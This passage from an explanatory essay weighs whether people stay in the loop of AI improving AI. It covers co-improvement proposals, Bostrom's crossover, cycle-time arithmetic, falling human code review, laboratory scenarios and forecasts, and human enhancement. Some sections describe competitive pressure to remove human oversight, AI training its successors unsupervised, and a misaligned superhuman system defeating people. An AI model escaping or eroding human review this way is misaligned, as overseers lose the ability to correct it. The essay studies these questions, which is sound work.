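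Weston and Foerster anticipate the reply that laboratories already do this. Current models do help with research, they answer, but mostly as a by-product of becoming better in general. Models became good at coding because companies worked hard on coding in particular, with tests to measure it and training data to improve it. They want the same effort to go into the skill of doing research with a person, across all of these activities:

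| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Identifying problems | Set goals, find current failures, propose unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a good result would be, then write and refine tests for it |
| Inventing methods | Devise architectures, algorithms, training data and code |
| Designing experiments | Plan the protocol, including runs that remove one component to see what it contributed |
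| Running experiments | Carry out work that takes many steps |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures and feed the findings back |
| Safety and alignment | Develop methods, and also the values and constitutions that AI should follow |
| Infrastructure | Design software pipelines and make results reproducible |
| Real-world use | Turn research into applications, which may reveal new problems |
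| Communication | Draft papers, figures and documentation, and check them |
| Group research | Combine the views of several people and AI systems into a plan |

The list goes well beyond Licklider's division of labour. He gave goals and hypotheses to people and calculation to the machine, while Weston and Foerster have both partners work on everything, including the choice of problem. That protects people from being left with a shrinking set of tasks, but it also means that no task is reserved for them. Weston and Foerster measure success by better research, and contrast this with "AI scientist" systems, which they see as speeding up the production of papers by automating it from end to end.

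Advocates of people and AI improving each other claim that this approach would uncover major new methods faster, keep research more transparent and easier to steer than AI improving itself directly, and draw more attention to making AI safe and centred on people.

### Faster and safer than what?

The argument for speed rests largely on history. Weston and Foerster point out that major advances in AI have tended to pair new data with a new method. The ImageNet image collection went with the neural network AlexNet, and web text went with large transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Later, collections of problems with checkable answers went with training models to reason step by step. Each advance took researchers much effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes research easier should bring the next one sooner. People and AI are currently good at different things,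 so together they should find it sooner still.

This is a good reason to expect researchers with AI to beat researchers without it. The argument that they would also beat AI working alone depends on the premise that AI "is not mature enough yet to fully self-improve". That premise is temporary, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". Their position paper includes no experiment comparing researchers who use AI with AI working alone. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace while people remain in control, which fits their view, but nobody has run a comparable laboratory without people.

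Weston and Foerster also argue that keeping people involved makes AI research safer. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" may pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need, but people who take part in each step have many chances to correct it. They also expect AI to help find the flaws in its own design. For example, they say jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, works because models don't understand that it is happening to them, so a more capable model might be safer. In the longer run, an AI with superhuman ability in the theory of machine learning might help people build provably safe systems. They favour open publication, with limits where misuse is a real danger, so that outsiders can check results and shared knowledge grows as AI improves.

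All of this depends on people understanding what they are reviewing. Suppose a model proposes a change to its successor's training along with a clear explanation, and a researcher approves it because the explanation seems reasonable. If she could not have recognised a bad proposal, her approval made nothing safer. What people learn from AI therefore matters even more for safety than for speed. A laboratory whose researchers learn little from their models can still move quickly for a while, but their oversight gets worse with every generation of models.

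### A stage or a lasting state?

Weston and Foerster concede that they expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", as the rival approach would. The difference is that people will have helped at each step and so will have had more opportunity to guide the result. Yet near the end of the paper they describe a world in which people are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision-making.

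They also expect AI to surpass people by a large margin on every measure of task performance. If "necessary" refers to ability, it is hard to see how people could still be necessary then. In terms of Cotra's milestones, people stop being necessary at adequacy, but working with them may remain faster until supremacy. So the claim about speed could stay true for much longer than the claim that people are needed, though not indefinitely.

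The two statements fit together if people remain necessary because laws, companies or the design of the systems give them the final decision. A trial, for example, needs a judge because the law requires one, and would still need one even if a machine could predict every verdict. Weston and Foerster's wording supports this reading, since they "envision" such a world and urge the AI community to "embrace and implement" it. Based on ability alone, then, co-improvement is a temporary stage. It will last only if people decide to keep it and can enforce that decision once co-improvement starts to slow them down.

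Co-improvement can still be worthwhile if it is only a stage. If AI research goes through ten years of it on the way to self-improving systems, people may understand those systems far better than if they had handed the research over to AI as soon as they could. Licklider made much the same case for the interim in which he expected people and computers to work together, though he did not know how long it would last.

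Jack Clark of Anthropic doubts that the co-improvement stage will last long. In his newsletter, *Import AI 437*, he called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve". He thought the paper on co-improvement read like the work of researchers who see automated AI research coming and describe how things would be saner if people could stay involved. He asked whether they were "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answered "Perhaps". His doubt is about where the field is heading rather than the merits of co-improvement. By May 2026, he was writing in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that "we might soon be able to build" an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. He works for one of the companies that would build it, so he is well informed, but his employer can also influence whether he turns out to be right.

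### Improvement spread over many tools

In AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the usual picture of self-improvement, the "legacy view" of a single AI that rewrites itself. He sees improvement happening through many specialised tools and the researchers who combine them.

Drexler's main example is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of its parameters would affect its error. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for every new type of model, which was slow and error-prone. Then Theano, a software library, and its successors automated the work. Many more people could now work on neural networks, and they could try designs whose formulas nobody would have wanted to derive by hand. Drexler writes that this, along with large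 datasets and graphics processors, set off the deep learning revolution.

He sees the same pattern across AI research today. Better methods for choosing a model's training settings often make the search at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination on a grid. Other tools write the low-level code that lets new designs run efficiently on chips. Removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but removing all of them would be revolutionary. No single tool needs to be general, because a collection of narrow tools can cover a wide range of work.

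Drexler's account explains why automating part of a job can leave people with more to do, but it doesn't show that this will continue. Automatic differentiation gave people more time to design networks, and some of the tools he lists now search for network designs automatically. People keep a role only if new tasks appear at least as fast as AI learns to do them, and if people are better at enough of the new ones. Drexler doesn't claim that they will be. He says that comprehensive automation of research tasks has become a matter "of timelines, not outcomes". He thinks people can still choose how to build AI systems, and he argues that open, steerable arrangements of tools are as useful as a single autonomous agent and less risky.

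Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect the next intelligence explosion to be social. They think general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, in a network that includes people. But spreading intelligence over many agents doesn't guarantee people a place among them, because AI agents could form a society and improve one another without any humans.

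### Narayanan's bet on amplification

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, bases his case on how slowly people and organisations change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, he told AI researchers that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. He ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", a term Weston and Foerster also use.

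Arvind Narayanan divides the effect of a technology into four stages. Methods improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators but kept the old layout of belts and gears, with disappointing results. It took 40 years to work out that electric power can go wherever it is needed, and to arrange factories around the assembly line. He made a similar point about the many bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

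Narayanan therefore warns that someone who expects AI to replace people may rush to make money before their skills lose their value. If AI amplifies people instead, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to develop judgement, taste and skills that complement it. But a person can also spend years on a skill that a model then acquires, so whether the advice is good depends on how likely replacement is.

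The argument about slow change is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI research, the part of the economy where the cycle takes place. AI companies build the models, use them before anyone else and can reorganise around them without waiting for customers or new labour laws. Narayanan himself observes that software engineers and AI researchers have been the first to face the question of how to adapt. He also says his framework applies only if there is no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. His case is therefore better evidence of how long people would remain important to the economy than of how long they would remain important to building AI.

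He has since helped to describe AI built for collaboration. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) proposes "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in halfway. In the paper's thought experiment, nobody has ever published source code, and AI companies have trained their coding agents to produce finished programs in machine code that no person can read. Programmers can only accept or reject the result. Real agents write readable code, so programmers can correct it, build on it and learn from it. Most professions have no comparable public record of how experts reach their results, so somebody would have to create one. Agents would also need to respond quickly, because a person can't have a real conversation with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question. Unger and Narayanan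 acknowledge that theirs is a minority position in AI.

### The premise they share

These writers disagree about how long the partnership will last, but each assumes that people supply something the loop needs for as long as it does. They differ on what people contribute, and some of those contributions would last longer than others.

Much of what people contribute is skill that machines currently lack, such as picking a promising experiment or noticing a suspicious result. Weston and Foerster's case for speed relies on these skills, as does Drexler's description of current research. A better model could match people at any of them. The "taste" that Narayanan describes may remain a human advantage for longer, but nobody has shown that a model can't learn it from enough examples of good and bad choices.

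Knowledge that exists only among people, and keeps changing, is harder to replace. The company Thinking Machines argues in a manifesto covered by *AI Should Amplify Human Judgment* (2026) that human knowledge is local, often unspoken and always developing, so AI has to work with people to get it. A nurse knows which of her ward's written procedures the staff actually follow, and the answer will be different next year. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) adds that developers usually train AI as if the world were fixed, but releasing a system changes how people behave, so its training data no longer match the world it acts in. Both arguments show that AI needs continuing contact with people, but not that it needs them as fellow researchers, because a system could learn a great deal by observing the nurse without making her any more capable.

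People also supply the aims. If the cycle is meant to serve people, then what they want on reflection partly defines success, however capable AI becomes. This is the most secure version of the premise, but it supports the weakest conclusion, because a cycle that ignored people's aims could still run, and might run faster.

People who make a real contribution may still not be kept in the loop if they take too long. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture giving its author's views and not the company's, imagines a firm whose AI systems do nearly everything better than rival firms' staff, even when those staff use AI. If people only slow the business down, competition gives its owners a strong reason to take their "hands off the wheel". According to the lecture, many in the industry expect this outcome but few will defend it aloud.

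Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI alone can complete a round of improvement in three weeks and human review adds one more. Rounds with people then have to produce a third more improvement than rounds without them to keep up. If a later system needs only three days for a round and review still takes a week, they have to produce more than three times as much. AI could shorten the review too, and people could check one round while the next is running. But unless review speeds up about as much as the rest of the work, people's contribution has to keep growing to be worth the wait. Experiments on teams of people and AI have only begun to test how large that contribution is.

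## The case that people drop out of the loop

People and AI could improve each other for years and still end up with AI that improves itself. Writers who expect this accept that mutual augmentation works, but they think each round moves more of the research to machines, until waiting for people slows progress more than their contributions speed it up.

### Vinge's two roads

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from building AI or from what he called intelligence amplification, which meant improving people's access to information and to each other until a person with a computer, or a network of people and computers, counted as superhuman.

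Vinge thought amplification was probably "a much easier road" than building AI. He argued that the human brain already solves the hardest design problems, whereas AI builders would have to work out what a mind is and then construct one. Some of the projects he proposed resemble co-improvement, such as decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it, and chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers.

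But he didn't expect a lasting partnership between ordinary people and their tools. He expected greater-than-human intelligence, reached by either route, to set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. In the best outcome he could imagine, people would become their own successors, and anyone who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly. He had also hoped to find that amplification was safer than AI, but he gave up that hope because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

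His reason for calling amplification easier is much weaker now that AI companies train models on huge amounts of text without first working out what a mind is.

### Why Engelbart's tools didn't run away

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked why Engelbart's plan to use better tools to build better tools had not set off an accelerating loop. Writing a paper is mostly thinking up good sentences and arguments, and a word processor helps only with the typing and rearranging. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's intellectual work went into fighting the typewriter, a tool he expected to raise productivity by 20% would raise it by only 2%.

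Even a large gain may happen only once. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code may make it 50% faster, but the faster version has no new ways to speed up code, so a second pass adds nothing. To start a loop, a tool would have to make people better at inventing the next tool. Yudkowsky thought that no mouse or website could do this for an average user, and that it would probably require rewiring the user's brain directly.

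He also pointed out that Engelbart's laboratory got most of its technology from outside. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. A loop can produce runaway growth only if it includes most of the processes that drive it.

Language models change part of this argument because they can suggest sentences, arguments and experiments, so a tool can now do some of the hard creative work. But these suggestions don't make the user's brain any faster, and if the model keeps getting better at the creative part, the improvement is in the machine rather than the user.

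### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book on superintelligence, gave a name to the point where a system takes in most of what drives it. He starts from a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Rising difficulty, as used earlier, is how fast recalcitrance increases. Crossover is the point after which most of the optimisation power comes from the system itself.

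In a made-up example where people supply 90 units of effort and the AI supplies 10, doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 100 to 110, or 10%. If people still supply 90 but the AI supplies 900, doubling the AI's contribution raises the total by 91%. After crossover, nearly all of each gain in the AI's ability therefore translates into faster improvement, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises about as fast.

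Crossover doesn't make people useless, because their minority share of the effort can still be work that AI can't do. An AI project also might never reach crossover. Many technologies attract growing interest and money but never supply most of their own inputs. AI has a better chance than most because AI can do much of the work of AI research, but AI companies also depend on chips, electricity and other people's discoveries. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but that doesn't put the company past crossover, because code is only one of the inputs.

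### A research cycle with and without people

In a hypothetical 10-day research cycle, eight days go on work that a machine could do, such as writing code and analysing data, and two go on human judgement about what to try and what the results mean. The table shows what happens if AI does the eight days of work 10 or 100 times faster.

| Who does the judging | Days per cycle, AI 10 times faster | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
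|---|---|---|---|
| People at their old speed | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| People at twice their old speed | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| AI | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

If people work at their old speed, judgement takes 2 of the 2.8 days, and no improvement in AI can push the speed-up past 5. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. It makes augmenting people very worthwhile, because doubling their speed saves a day per cycle, while making the AI 20 times faster instead of 10 would save only 0.4 days.

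Handing people's part of the work to the AI saves 1.8 days, though, and the advantage of doing so grows as AI improves. When AI is 10 times faster, a laboratory without people runs 1.8 times as fast as one whose people have doubled their speed. When AI is 100 times faster, the laboratory without people runs almost 11 times as fast.

The example favors removing people because it assumes that all eight days can shrink. If four of them are spent waiting for training runs that nobody can speed up, and AI is 10 times faster at everything else, the three speed-ups become 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2. Removing the people then gives a gain of only 17% over doubling their speed. The example also assumes that AI judges as well as people do.

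### What happened to code review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally checks before they are added.

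By April 2026 the average active developer at the company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. AI accounted for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

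Coding had sped up more than people's judgement, and the company kept its pace by applying less judgement to each change. Its target was based on the number of merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code. If quality did hold up, much of the human review was adding little, which would support the case for removing people.

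This was one company, which makes customer-support software and had unlimited access to AI tools. The evidence from AI developers is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

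### Anthropic's stages and scenarios

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. It divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. In 2025, coding agents began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents could run code on their own and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves.

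At each stage the human job moves one step back, from writing code to reviewing it and from running experiments to choosing them. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of them think it already is.

It then describes three possible futures:

- Progress stalls, either because good research judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
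- AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
- AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power sets the pace. People mostly check and oversee what the systems do.

Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second future, in which mutual augmentation continues with people in a narrower role, but that future may not be stable. If 100 people do the work of 100,000, each directs work that used to take 1,000. Anthropic's staff already had more new ideas and projects in 2026 than the company could pursue. The more productive each person becomes, the more work is delayed by every hour spent waiting for that person. The company isn't forced to stop waiting, but the temptation to do so grows every year. Anthropic's figures come from its own records,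 and it sells the product they describe.

### Clark's forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, published on 4 May 2026, Jack Clark gave about a 60% chance of reaching the last stage by the end of 2028, when a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He gave 30% for 2027. He didn't expect it in 2026, though he thought a smaller model might manage it within a year or two. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's account, so his forecast and its scenarios aren't independent.

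He argues that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that engineering produces most of the progress. Researchers scale a system up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again, while ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. When he wrote, AI had not yet matched people at some of this engineering. In a test that asks AI agents to improve small language models by further training, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%.

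Clark's odds for 2027 are lower because he thinks research also needs some creativity, and he had seen only hints of it in AI systems. A team of mathematicians had tried a system based on Google's Gemini on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach to AI has a basic flaw that people will have to fix.

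Other researchers disagree about when such a loop could happen and whether it is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Even if Clark is right, people might not drop out of the loop in 2028, because such a model would have reached what Cotra calls adequacy but not necessarily supremacy, the point at which people only slow the work down.

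### Can AI choose problems and judge results?

For people to drop out, AI has to take over the two days of judgement. It is already very good at reaching goals that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

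Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026.

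Those were moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. In 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two results mean that researchers in early 2026 still chose better overall, unless more than about two thirds of their steps were wrong turns. The improvement over five months is evidence that the gap is closing, but it comes from the half of the test that was easier for the models.

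A bigger experiment gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning methods didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

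However, AI may not need to match people's judgement. When AI is 10 times faster in the example above, a laboratory without people completes 10 cycles in the time that one with faster people completes 5.6. The laboratory without people makes more progress if its average cycle is worth more than 56% as much as the other's. Speed can make up for many mediocre choices if bad experiments use little computing power. When half the machine work is waiting for training runs, the threshold rises to 85%, and every bad choice takes up chip time that a better experiment could have used. People's judgement is therefore likely to stay valuable longest in decisions about large training runs.

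### Would developers give up control for speed?

Even if AI could do the judging, people would have to decide to let it, and Vinge thought competition would push them to. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also expected competition to favor machines without built-in safety rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable.

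The example shows how strong the pressure to remove people could be. Suppose a leading laboratory keeps its people, who work at twice their old speed, and a rival six months behind removes them. If the leader's overall speed-up is 5.6 and the rival's is 10, the rival catches up in about six weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that self-improvement makes it more likely that the winner of such a race takes everything, which gives both sides more reason to hurry. But if training runs can't be shortened, catching up takes about a year and a half, which leaves the leader time to respond.

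Developers also have selfish reasons to stay in control. A laboratory that can't tell whether a change helped may spend months building on a mistake. Clark points out that small errors add up when each model builds the next: a method for keeping models aligned with people's intentions that is 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. (This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way.)

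Vinge's argument is strongest against a ban that only some competitors obey. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It cites arms-control treaties as a precedent, but warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

A developer can also involve people in only some of the cycles. If AI runs nine of every ten cycles alone and people spend their usual two days on the tenth, ten cycles take 11.8 days instead of 100. That is a speed-up of 8.5, compared with 10 if people were not involved at all, but people then have two days to understand ten rounds of changes. When AI is 100 times faster, the same arrangement gives a speed-up of about 34 out of a possible 100, and the developer is again tempted to make the checks rarer.

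## The case for enhancing human minds directly

A laboratory that keeps people in the loop has to wait for their judgement, and better tools shorten only part of the wait. Supporters of direct enhancement want to shorten the rest by changing the brain itself, with drugs, electrical stimulation, implants or genetic selection. (People can also get better by learning from AI, but that works through ordinary study and practice.)

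These supporters agree that people with unaltered brains will eventually fall too far behind AI to steer it, but they disagree about what should happen to AI in the meantime. Some want people to merge with AI as it advances, so that both improve together. Others want governments to halt AI development until enhanced people can resume it safely.

### Merging with AI as it advances

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with them. He expected microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to eventually link neurons to outside computers. The added part of the mind would use the same technology as AI, so it could improve as fast as AI does.

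That deals with the problem of pace, but it leaves open who is improving. If the biological part of a merged mind stays at 1 unit while the artificial part grows from 1 to 1,000, the whole grows about 500-fold, and the biological part ends up supplying about a thousandth of it. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, one participant claims that a team of people and ever-better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another raises the same worry, replying that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI.

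Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, is more concerned with how slowly people and computers communicate. He said in 2018 that Neuralink's purpose was a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain such that we can be symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a different reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so humans and AI should form a single team. He guesses that if people don't manage that, they will have been "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". He thinks the merge has already begun as a "co-evolution", in which AI affects people and people then improve the AI.

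Altman's definition of merging includes both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, so it is wide enough to cover ordinary mutual augmentation. As evidence that the merge has begun, he describes feeds that he found very hard to resist and people taking instructions from their phones. These examples do little to recommend merging, since they are closer to drift of aims than to enhancement.

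Altman has since written that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people rather than entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the essay. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even the good outcome he hopes for would end the human species. That depends on whether a merged person still counts as human.

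Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, supports merging people with computers as part of what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially ones that don't put a central authority in charge. He fears that even a kind superintelligence would keep people like pets, and in remarks reported by ForkLog he says that human well-being depends on cooperation between people and computers. He suggests starting with brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the time it takes a person and a machine to communicate from seconds to milliseconds and require less mental effort. Biological improvements to the brain could follow, and perhaps eventually uploading minds to computers.

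### Halting AI until people are ready

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a merge would come too late. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train modern AI systems without designing their inner workings, so they can't reliably choose what the systems will end up wanting.
2. A system far more capable than people, with aims that differ from theirs, would defeat them.
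3. Researchers can't learn from that mistake and try again, because nobody would survive it.
4. Governments therefore have to stop the development of such systems everywhere, by treaty and with controls on advanced chips.

A halt gains time but doesn't solve the problem of giving AI the right aims. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence could solve it. MIRI's interest in enhancement is much older than their book. Its *New Paper* announced a study of embryo selection that Carl Shulman co-wrote as a research fellow there.

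If the first two steps are right, merging has a serious flaw, because people would be connecting their brains to systems whose aims nobody can verify. But the case for merging partly assumes that the plan to halt AI won't succeed, since it needs governments to cooperate for a very long time. *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that strict limits would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It says people will probably gamble on AI instead, and predicts that they will then need to fuse with machines faster to keep a grasp on the world.

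The two plans also differ in how fast enhancement must progress. Enhancement has to keep up with AI if AI keeps advancing, but it can be slow if AI development is halted, as long as it eventually produces people who are much better at the hardest research.

### Drugs and stimulation

Drugs can act within an hour, but their measured effects are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in which healthy adults took a stimulant before cognitive tests. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised scores by about 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, raised them by about 0.21, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about 2 and 3 points, and they last only until the drug wears off.

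Stimulants may not help people with harder problems at all. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people either a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose which items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were worse.

Electrical stimulation of the brain has a mixed record. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of weak direct current applied through the scalp and found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking. Grover and colleagues (2022) had better results with alternating current. After 20 minutes of stimulation on four consecutive days, people aged 65 to 88 remembered word lists better, and the improvement lasted at least a month. A researcher in her thirties might not gain as much, since she may have less to regain.

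Small effects can still be worth having. Bostrom pointed out that if the world has 10 million scientists, a safe drug that improved everyone's thinking by 1% would help science about as much as 100,000 more scientists. But the gain would come only once, much like the gain from Yudkowsky's compiler, so it wouldn't make the cycle self-sustaining.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA at many sites and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Researchers estimate the genetic effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results or years of schooling.

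The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

$$\text{gain} = i(n) \times \sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos, and *i(n)* is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred therefore increases the gain by about 63%, while a better score that doubles *σ* would double it.

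*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) sets *σ* at 7.5 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, written later by an advocate of genetic enhancement, gives an estimate about half as large.

| Number of embryos | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom | Gain in IQ points, *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | about 2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | about 6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
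| 1,000 | 24.3 | – |

*Choose the best of your virtual children*, a 2016 blog post about the 2014 paper, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But no genetic score available then could separate embryos that well. In 2019 simulations described in Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the best of ten embryos was only about 3 points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5. The researchers also looked at large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families, and genetic scores predict height better than they predict intelligence.

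IVF reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern modelled these losses using the scores available in 2016 and data from two groups of patients. The expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

Scores have since improved. A simulation in the sceptical article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a gain of 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, the same as the advocate's figure, so the disagreement is largely about whether 6 points matter. The article notes that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. This gives a couple good reason not to expect a visible difference in their own child, but the gain could still matter for a population, because random differences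 between tests average out over many people while a real shift of 6 points remains.

If every child's IQ were 6 points higher and the spread stayed the same, the share above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 215. But Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF to select embryos for IQ. At 10%, the number of people above 145 would rise by only a quarter, and that assumes ten usable embryos per couple, when about five is typical. For comparison, average IQ scores rose about 3 points a decade for much of the 20th century without any genetic selection, according to *SRG 4*.

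Shulman and Bostrom did not expect embryo selection alone to have drastic effects within 50 years, but they saw far more potential in iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Each round might take six months or less. Five rounds of 6 points each would add 30 points, but later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up genetic variation and the scores become less reliable for combinations of genes that no living person has.

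The overview *Iterated embryo selection* explains that the technique's main obstacle is turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. Based on the science of 2016 and 2017, Gwern thought the technique was more than ten years away, would cost $1 million to $100 million, and might never become practical.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

In a typical research system, a surgeon places an array of about 100 electrodes in a part of the brain that plans or controls movement. The electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. A paralysed user then tries to make specified movements or say specified sentences, and a program learns which spike patterns go with each attempt. It can then turn new attempts into cursor movements, letters or words, often using a language model to pick the most likely wording.

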